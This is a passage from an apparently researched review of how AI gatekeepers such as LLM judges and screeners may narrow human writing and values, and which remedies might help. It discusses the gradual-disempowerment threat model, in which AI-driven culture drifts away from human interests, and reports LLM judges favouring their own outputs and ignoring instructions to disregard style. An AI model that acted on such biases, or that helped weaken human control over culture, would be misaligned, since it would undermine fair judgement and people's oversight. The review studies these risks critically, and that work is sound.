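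In simulations by the philosopher Jingyi Wu, groups whose members copied any solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one, because they explored more options before settling. A gatekeeper that publicises only its top choices encourages people to copy the best one, as the students in the ranking competitions did when they copied winning texts. In Wu's simulations, though, the best solution really is the best available at the time, while an AI judge may reward something other than quality. Inquiry suffers most when methods and hypotheses converge. It may benefit if every abstract follows the same order, because scientists can then compare results more easily.

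Mill's argument for individuality concerns the person more than the group. He wrote that judgment and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice", and that someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom makes no choice. Poets who try many forms and all settle on the sonnet have exercised their judgment, while poets who each obey a different tool's advice may exercise none, even if their poems are more varied. On this view, anticipatory adaptation can do harm even if the writer guesses wrong about the gatekeeper and the field stays as varied as before. Mill complained that his contemporaries asked what people of their position usually did instead of what they themselves preferred, and a writer who asks only what will score well does much the same. But Mill was thinking of whole ways of life, and his argument is weaker for choices such as the layout of a résumé,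 through which few people express their individuality.

Finally, a community may value its ways of writing because they are its own, whether or not they help anyone else. Convergence between communities threatens this heritage, and a worldwide count of styles might not show the loss. If Indian and American writers borrowed freely from each other, each writer might become more versatile, but the two traditions could become impossible to tell apart. Wording and structure matter here as much as ideas, because people also inherit dialect, forms of address and ways of structuring a story.

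### From style to values

The fear that AI gatekeepers could change values as well as prose depends on four claims: that gatekeepers favour a style, that the style carries assumptions, that creators adopt those assumptions along with the wording, and that audiences and later AI models learn from the resulting work. If each claim is 70% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 24%.

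The first claim has fair support for some kinds of text. AI judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions far more often than people did, but they showed no such preference in the literary exercises. Both tests used AI models that are now old as judges.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that people express identity, values and culture through style. Researchers can estimate a writer's age, personality or social position from how she writes. But this doesn't show that a new style changes the person. For example, someone who drops a regional phrase from a cover letter is still from that region. Styles also differ in how much they assume about the world and the reader. Bullet points assume very little, while a description of a festival that explains what locals already know assumes a reader from somewhere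 else.

The best experiment on this claim is by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English, three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random subset of each group saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept or ignore them. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not told it to write like an American.

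| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program correctly identifies the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Program correctly identifies the writer's country, leave requests | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 54% | 44% |

The leave requests are the most informative, because they contain no festivals or dishes that would show which group the writer belonged to. The two groups had still become harder to tell apart by how they made the request. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain this, since the AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

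The researchers compared writers who had AI help with unaided writers from the other country to see which group's style had moved. With AI, Indians' writing moved 0.22 standard deviations closer to Americans' unaided style, while Americans' writing moved 0.12 closer to Indians'. This suggests a shift towards Western style, but both effects are small. The significance tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although all the texts come from 118 people.

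The texts show what could be lost. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows, while one using AI wrote about lights, sweets, new clothes and "joyous celebrations". Someone writing about biryani without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while someone using AI praised its "rich flavors". The evidence that preferences changed is much weaker. Indian participants chose sushi in three texts written with AI and in none written without it, but the share who chose Christmas was nearly the same with and without AI (5 of 36 and 3 of 24).

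These results support the claim that a model's default phrases can carry an outsider's view of a culture. However, they concern writing with AI, and GPT-4o supplied about half of the Indian participants' text. A judge with similar training might prefer the generic description of Diwali to the detailed one, but the experiment did not test this. One group of LLM evaluators gave higher marks to text in Hindi than in English, so AI judges do not always favour the West.

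The weakest claim is that creators adopt a style's assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated model shifted their views towards the model's, but again the AI was helping, not judging. The job applicants who described themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor may not have changed how they think. The students in *Driving the Herd* adopted rewarded vocabulary without measurably changing what they wrote about. The shop owner who keeps one blog for people and another for robots seems to separate the two easily. Researchers could test the claim by surveying writers' opinions before and after months of writing for an AI judge, and comparing any changes with those among writers judged by humans.

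Audiences' values could change even if no writer's do, because selection can narrow the views people encounter. If AI reviewers rejected more papers about risks, for example, readers would see fewer of them, though every author still believed what she wrote. So the worry remains even though the third claim is weak.

There is some evidence for the fourth claim, but it is mostly about words. People pick up a chatbot's vocabulary and use it in speech, but this doesn't show that they pick up its values. In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, Jan Kulveit gives an example of AI learning from something a person published because of AI. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, an idea from an 11-year-old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited her article when recommending an eighth of a cup of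 glue. Kulveit says the article got into training data, but the systems that cited it may have looked it up instead. Either way, the mistake was easy to spot because people know glue is not food, whereas a slight preference for one way of describing a festival would be much harder to notice.

### Could beliefs lock in?

If AI models learn from people who have learned from AI, the influence forms a loop. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such loops will eventually lead a population to agree on false beliefs that are hard to change. Lock-in is a state in which current beliefs or styles reinforce themselves so strongly that alternatives can hardly return.

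In their model, one LLM and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making new, imprecise measurements and combines them with the LLM's estimate. The LLM builds its estimate from everyone's views and reports it back. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own views, so they count the same evidence twice and become overconfident. The LLM then learns from their updated views, and people count the evidence again in the next round.

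Let λ₁ be the weight the LLM gives to each person's stated certainty, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the LLM's, where 1 means taking it at face value. The group is certain to miss the truth if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which old certainty grows each time it passes from the people to the LLM and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, old certainty quadruples on each round trip, while new measurements add only a fixed amount, so early errors outweigh later evidence. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so old certainty fades and the group finds the truth.

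With millions of users, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid, but only if the LLM adds up everyone's certainty. If it instead gives each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, so that the weights add up to 1, the left side equals λ₂, and the group locks in only if people trust the LLM's view more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows. The model also concerns a question with a true answer that people can keep measuring, and most questions of style and value have no such answer.

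In one simulation of opinions, GPT-4.1-Nano played a hundred agents and an authority they consulted. The agents started with views on four contested questions taken from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted the authority, which had read all their views. On all four questions, the agents' views converged near one extreme. But the simulation leaves out much of what keeps people's opinions apart, because the same small LLM played every agent and the agents received no new evidence from outside.

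The researchers also looked for a loop in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over 12 months. They measured variety by how far apart the concepts in people's messages were in a tree of related ideas. The variety of concepts about morality, politics or religion fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

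The downward turns fit the hypothesis, but people may have used the new versions for other tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped. Messages also show what people discuss, not what they believe. A year is too short to tell whether the lost variety will return. Other forces work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people's opinions.

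The study is about conversation, but a gatekeeper could create a similar loop. The "la Caixa" Foundation retrains its models on data that include the proposals those models helped to remove. Qiu and colleagues suggest that science could follow a path LLMs favour if authors and reviewers both use them, and call for evidence from real fields. People can also influence AI through training. Han and colleagues propose studying human feedback in training as cultural selection on AI, because people's ratings determine which of a model's habits survive.

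### When culture no longer depends on people

A more radical argument is that culture could stop serving people even without false beliefs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that small advances in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. These systems serve people partly because people steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people to work, think and take part. If AI can do the work and the thinking, that dependence weakens.

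Kulveit explains the cultural part in his essay on the Xhosa, a people of southern Africa. In 1856 a young woman prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief died out with the community that held it. Kulveit argues that ideas have until now needed human minds to spread, so ideas that destroy their hosts tend to disappear. He compares this with how a virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads poorly, while nothing limits how deadly it is to a species it infects only occasionally. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems could likewise be very bad for people and still keep spreading.

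AI gatekeepers would be a partial step in this direction. People still write novels and grant proposals, but a machine's approval replaces some of the human approval that ideas once needed. If AI search summarises a page that hardly anyone opens, the page can succeed without pleasing any reader. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests another step. People will probably compete with others who use AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If the people using AI win because they are faster, and their work expresses human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still put their names to it. Gatekeepers that favoured AI-assisted work would speed this up.

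*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment begins in culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper treats social media algorithms as proof that machine selection can radicalise politics and shift elections, but Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews of echo chamber research have reached no definite conclusion.

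Readers of Kulveit's essay raised strong objections. One pointed out that most ideas already spread without Xhosa minds, yet the world's culture has not evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another observed that ideas which do not need people would have no tendency to help or harm them. Such ideas could still do harm if they competed for people's money or attention, which Kulveit considers more likely than outright self-destruction. When a reader asked for concrete mechanisms, Kulveit listed several, including a culture that gradually restricts human freedom in the name of preventing harm, and people who hand over resources because they regard AI as humanity's rightful successor. These are possible, but nobody has shown that gatekeepers now push people towards any of them.

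Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper on gradual disempowerment considers only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects trends to branch or reverse because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. Some people are already resisting, such as writers who insert typos to avoid sounding like AI and readers who turned against *Shy Girl*. However, this resistance may not protect variety. Mezeklieva's volunteers simplified their vocabulary when they tried to make AI text sound human.

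### The case that convergence is benign

AI gatekeepers should be compared with the human gatekeepers we already have. Long before AI, Mill blamed schooling, trade, newspapers and public opinion for making the English alike. He warned that Europe could become like China, which by his account gave honour and power to those who had best absorbed the approved wisdom. His claim that China had stood still for thousands of years is bad history, but people can clearly build selection systems that reward conformity. Editors and reviewers also favour prestigious institutions and exclude outsiders. An AI judge that reads every submission could be fairer. Six LLM reviewers showed no significant preference between native and non-native wording. These points count strongly against the assumption that human selection protects variety, but they count for less if one model replaces hundreds of editors who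 make different mistakes.

Shared standards also help readers and writers. A doctor comparing twenty trials can find the sample size faster if every report puts it in the same place. Standard phrases may help colleagues judge a second-language writer's results instead of her English. In the cross-cultural experiment, Indians with AI finished their texts 35% faster than those without. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani acknowledge that LLMs can make communication more efficient, especially in formal settings. Much of this benefit comes from common wording and structure, so people can often get it without giving up varied ideas. But one standard does not suit everyone equally. The Indian participants changed AI suggestions in more of their texts than the Americans did, and saved less time per suggestion.

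People also tire of the familiar. If every novel opened in the same way, readers would welcome one that didn't, and publishers would have a reason to look for it. Boredom therefore favours rare styles, but only among work that readers get to see. Fashions can also change without creating variety at any one time. Mill observed that custom in his day allowed change "provided all change together": everyone dressed alike, in a style that changed once or twice a year.

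Some convergence is good because it comes from exploring alternatives and finding what works. For example, doctors save lives by agreeing on an effective treatment, even though their practices become less varied. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that whatever keeps scientists' practices diverse can also do harm if it delays agreement on a successful theory. Mill himself wanted people to try new ways of living partly to learn which ones deserved to become customs. Convergence through an AI gatekeeper is benign in this sense to the extent that the gatekeeper's scores track what makes the work good. Whether they do is easiest to establish where someone can check the result, as in a prediction contest, and hardest for novels and moral arguments, where people disagree about what good work is.

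Protecting the values people hold now could keep those values from improving. A society that had fixed its values while it accepted slavery would have kept slavery, and Qiu and colleagues name slavery and racism among the harmful beliefs on which a population could converge. A change in values under AI influence could therefore be an improvement, for example if AI judges considered work by people whom human editors had ignored. The aim should be to protect people's ability to notice mistakes and change course, which requires that dissenting work still gets written and finds readers.

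Kulveit doubts that people would recognise the loss of this ability. He expects disempowerment to feel fine, because the culture of the time would give people reasons to see it as moral progress. That could happen, but if approval counts as a sign of manipulation, even real progress could not be evidence against his view. A better test is whether people still approve of a change after hearing the strongest case against it, and whether they could reverse it if they did not. A gatekeeper that filters out the opposing case makes this test harder to apply, even if it favours good values.

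## What could stop AI gatekeepers from narrowing what people make?

The people who run an AI gatekeeper can try to weaken its preference for a style, let some work through by a route that the preference doesn't affect, or change what writers believe about the gatekeeper. Tests of these remedies mostly measure how the gatekeeper's choices change. None of the tests below followed human writers over several rounds to see whether their work stayed varied.

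### Several judges instead of one

A panel helps if its members make different mistakes, because a work that one judge undervalues can win over the others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far LLMs' mistakes differ. Nine models from seven families decided how one sentence related to another, for instance whether it followed or contradicted it. They did this for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also labelled, and Kohli counted the people's majority answer as correct. A formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent judges the panel is worth:

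n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On each of three datasets, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

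Buying models from different companies is not enough to prevent shared errors. The two models with the most similar errors were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that a panel of ten LLMs was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and found that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to four to six independent judges, though he had to simulate these groups from pooled answers.

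A panel of AI judges can weaken a shared preference if some members lack it. Xu and colleagues combined each large résumé judge with two small models that had little preference for their own summaries, and let the majority decide. GPT-4o's bias towards its own summaries over human ones fell from 82 percentage points to 30. This fall doesn't by itself show that the panel judges well, because two judges that voted at random would also halve the bias, to 41 points, while halving the panel's ability to recognise a better résumé.

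Clear criteria can matter more than the number of judges. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that one LLM was enough to grade exam answers if it had the official answer and scoring criteria. Using more LLMs mainly reduced the risk of happening to pick a poor judge. Grading became much less reliable without an official answer, which essays and grant proposals don't have. Criteria also don't remove the influence of style. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), LLMs that judged by a rubric generally chose the better response less often when the worse one was longer or more heavily formatted.

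### Telling the judge to ignore style

The easiest remedy is to give the AI gatekeeper an instruction, but the effect varies widely between models. When Xu and colleagues told models judging résumés not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text, the bias fell from 79 points to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, told two LLMs not to penalise grammar, informal language or writing style. Both still marked down essays that the researchers had reworded without changing the content. Informal wording lowered essay scores by 1.9 points out of ten with one model and 1.2 with the other, and non-native phrasing lowered them by 1.35 and 0.9. Scores for mathematics and programming answers fell very little. So the instruction failed on essays, where a gatekeeper's bias about style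 matters most.

Asking an AI judge to reason step by step somewhat reduces its bias toward formatted text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared nine methods of reducing bias, using pairs of texts with the same content, one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. He measured bias as the share of choices for the formatted text minus the share for the plain one. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. However, Kohli found that such reasoning made judges' errors more alike, so his panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges instead of 2.2.

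*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 600 research ideas, each written in 15 versions. Prompting the judges to consider the influence of style slightly increased its average effect on scores, from 0.57 points to 0.58. The researchers then trained a separate model to identify each text's style and flag what the judge should discount. This reduced the effect only to 0.50, but the judges then preferred a sound idea in plain words to a weak one in impressive words 90% of the time, up from 55%. One judge had almost no style bias before any correction, but only because it gave nearly every idea the same score.

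### Rewriting every entry in one style

If software rewrites all entries in one style before judging, writers gain nothing by imitating the style the judge likes. Rewriting a whole research paper with an LLM costs only about $0.25. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) rewrote research ideas from four sources this way before comparing them. Each idea became a document with a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words, including equations.

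The common format can itself become a house style. These lengths came from papers chosen for talks at the ICLR conference, and equations had to be added even to an idea that didn't need them. The researchers also removed notes in which one of the four sources admitted to unresolved design choices, because the judge might have penalised that source for being honest. Applicants whose candid notes are removed have less reason to write them next time.

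Rewriting a text to hide its style may still leave an AI judge preferring ideas it agrees with. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had LLMs choose between their own wrong answer to a reading question and another model's right answer. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made it choose that answer less often. But when the judge first paraphrased the other answer in its own style, its preference for its own answer grew. The researchers concluded that once the answers shared a style, the judge chose the one it agreed with. If essays were rewritten before judging, writers could face less pressure to match the judge's wording and more to match its opinions.

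Some of an LLM judge's errors have little to do with style. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) took 72 student answers that an LLM had badly misjudged and rewrote them in a standard format. The LLM still badly misjudged 88.9% of them. Rewriting can also change a text's meaning, as when Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed a student's view of self-driving cars. Rewriting a novel or a poem removes much of what the judge is supposed to assess.

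### Checking scores against human readers

A gatekeeper's operator can ask people to judge a random sample of the works the AI has judged, including rejected ones, and correct the AI where it consistently differs from them. Even a small check can suggest where they differ. Soumik had two people compare 30 of his pairs, and they preferred the formatted text 57% of the time. Four of the five LLMs preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human figure.

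The main cost is paying readers for their time. In the caption experiment by Almog and colleagues, having the student graders mark a random 5% of the captions would have cost about $324.

The readers need to differ from one another, or the operator will replace the AI's taste with one group's. Correcting the AI to match the readers' average opinion would still give writers a single target. The operator could instead keep each group's scores separate and accept some works that only one group rates highly.

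### Reserving places for unusual work

Some funders let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule a panel, on the theory that average scores work against proposals that one reviewer loves and the others dislike. Since 2017, the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one programme a "golden ticket" that guarantees funding for one proposal. The US National Science Foundation has proposed trials of the idea in its 2027 budget request.

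Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested this theory on 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. Wang compared ways of allocating hypothetical extra places, equal to 10% of those the conference had filled. To imitate golden tickets, Wang chose papers whose highest score stood furthest above the next highest, after adjusting for the average score. Papers chosen by average score alone later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the golden-ticket papers, which did about as well as papers drawn at random.

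This supports the objection that reserved places sacrifice quality, at least if citations measure it. But citations may undervalue unusual work, and a reviewer with only one ticket might use it more wisely than a formula does. Wang also did not measure whether the golden-ticket papers were more unusual. They may not have been, since he cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. Golden tickets have a further problem with LLM judges, since if the judges share a taste, one will seldom favor a paper that the others don't.

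A gatekeeper could instead reserve places for work that differs from recent winners. In the worked example, the favoured style starts at 20% of works and reaches 94% after ten rounds. If one place in ten always goes to work in another style, the favoured style reaches only 62% in the same period and eventually settles at 70%. However, someone has to define what counts as different, and writers could then make their work superficially odd to meet that definition.

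### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, funders usually set a minimum standard and draw winners at random from the proposals that meet it. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that have used this method. Applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured it by about two to one, according to research that Wang cites.

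Suppose that half the works in the example, picked at random, enter a lottery with a fixed 22% chance of acceptance. This equals the gatekeeper's overall acceptance rate at the start, so the lottery initially fills half the places. Works in the favoured style now have a 26% chance of acceptance, and others have 21%. The style's share reaches about 68% after ten rounds instead of 94%, and takes 19 rounds to reach 94%. The lottery slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because the gatekeeper still favours the style when judging the other half of the works.

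The order of the steps also matters. If the gatekeeper first shortlists 60% of the works in its favoured style and 40% of the rest, and a lottery then picks half of the shortlist, the chances of selection are again 30% and 20%, so the lottery does not change the drift.

| Rule | Share after ten rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper fills every place | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Gatekeeper makes a shortlist, then a lottery | 94% | Nearly 100% |
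| A fix halves the preference (25% against 20%) | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| Half the works enter a lottery instead | 68% | Nearly 100% |
| One place in ten goes to other styles | 62% | 70% |

Reserving a place for other styles ends the drift because people will always have examples of those styles to copy, however rare they become. A lottery doesn't guarantee this because it picks those styles only in proportion to how common they are.

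A funder that uses AI to screen proposals would therefore do better to run at least part of the lottery before the screening. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study of a German funding scheme in which a lottery before peer review was associated with more women among those selected and lower estimated costs.

A lottery among all proposals that meet a standard can pick one that barely qualifies over one that is clearly better. Wang's results support this objection: papers with the best average scores went on to earn more citations than papers drawn at random. The loss should be smallest near the cut-off, where scores are the weakest guide to merit. In an Australian study that Wang cites, 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. A funder could accept the clearly best proposals, reject the clearly worst and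 draw lots for the rest, as researchers have suggested for the Swiss National Science Foundation. But if an AI decides which proposals are clearly best, those places will still go to the kind of work it rates highly.

### Exploration in ranking

A ranking system can explore by showing people some works that it would normally rank low. In the model by Hron and colleagues, heavy exploration favoured work for the average consumer, even though exploration seems likely to help unusual creators.

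Exploration may be more useful for correcting the judge. The "la Caixa" Foundation, for example, could send a random tenth of the proposals its AI screen rejects to full review. This would show whether the models were rejecting good work, but at the 2023 rate it would add only about six reviews a year, so finding a mistake could take years. On a platform, exploration means that readers see more works they don't like.

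### People who make the final decision

Funders at DORA's meetings agreed that a person must always keep final responsibility for decisions, but someone can be responsible without having thought independently. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. Baumann and colleagues warn that reviewers who see AI suggestions may defer to them, which would make human reviews more alike too.

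A stronger safeguard is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This protects their independence but loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. The consultancy Technopolis Group suggests using AI mainly for administrative checks, such as finding missing documents. In one Portuguese scheme, this kind of help raised reviewers' productivity by about 20%. When AI does more than this, Technopolis recommends recording which version of the tool analysed which part of an application, who was responsible, and whether that person accepted, changed or rejected the output. An auditor could then notice a reviewer who accepts every output.

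### Telling writers what is assessed

European law requires some disclosure, which helps people challenge decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This duty can apply even when a person signs off on the outcome. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk but, according to Technopolis Group, does not settle how funders may use AI to evaluate proposals.

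People who are told only that an AI will judge them can change their work to fit what they think it rewards. Goergen and colleagues found that applicants stopped presenting themselves as more analytical after considering how they might be wrong about the AI. An employer could therefore tell applicants which qualities it is looking for, as well as whether a person or an AI will assess them, for example by stating that it values intuition as much as analysis.

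Stating the criteria may not be enough. Almog and colleagues gave everyone the same three criteria for captions, yet people who expected ChatGPT to grade them still wrote longer ones. Very detailed criteria also make gaming easier, as search engine optimization shows. Telling writers that style does not count could reassure them, but it has to be true. The essay graders were told to ignore style and marked essays down for it anyway, so an operator should test the judge before promising this.

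### Testing before deployment

Baumann and colleagues propose three requirements for AI in peer review. Organisers should check that authors cannot easily manipulate the system and that it rarely reports errors that do not exist, since some tools have false-positive rates of up to 35%. Organisers should also publish the prompts and model versions they use.

Two conferences are running tests of this kind. In the NeurIPS 2026 experiment, area chairs assess reviews without knowing whether an LLM helped the reviewer, and both authors and reviewers must consent. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, shows AI reviews only to authors, after they have replied to their human reviewers, and asks them how accurate and relevant the AI reviews were. Both designs can reveal bad reviews before they affect decisions, but neither measures whether authors start to write differently.

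Hron and colleagues point out that that effect is hard to test in advance, because creators adapt slowly and a platform cannot easily give two groups of creators different algorithms without restricting who sees their work. They suggest simulating creators' responses before launching a new algorithm. In their trial with film ratings, a more detailed model of users' tastes pushed simulated creators further towards works that suited men, who made up 71% of the users. Real creators may behave differently, so an operator would still need to compare the simulation with what people submit after launch, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.
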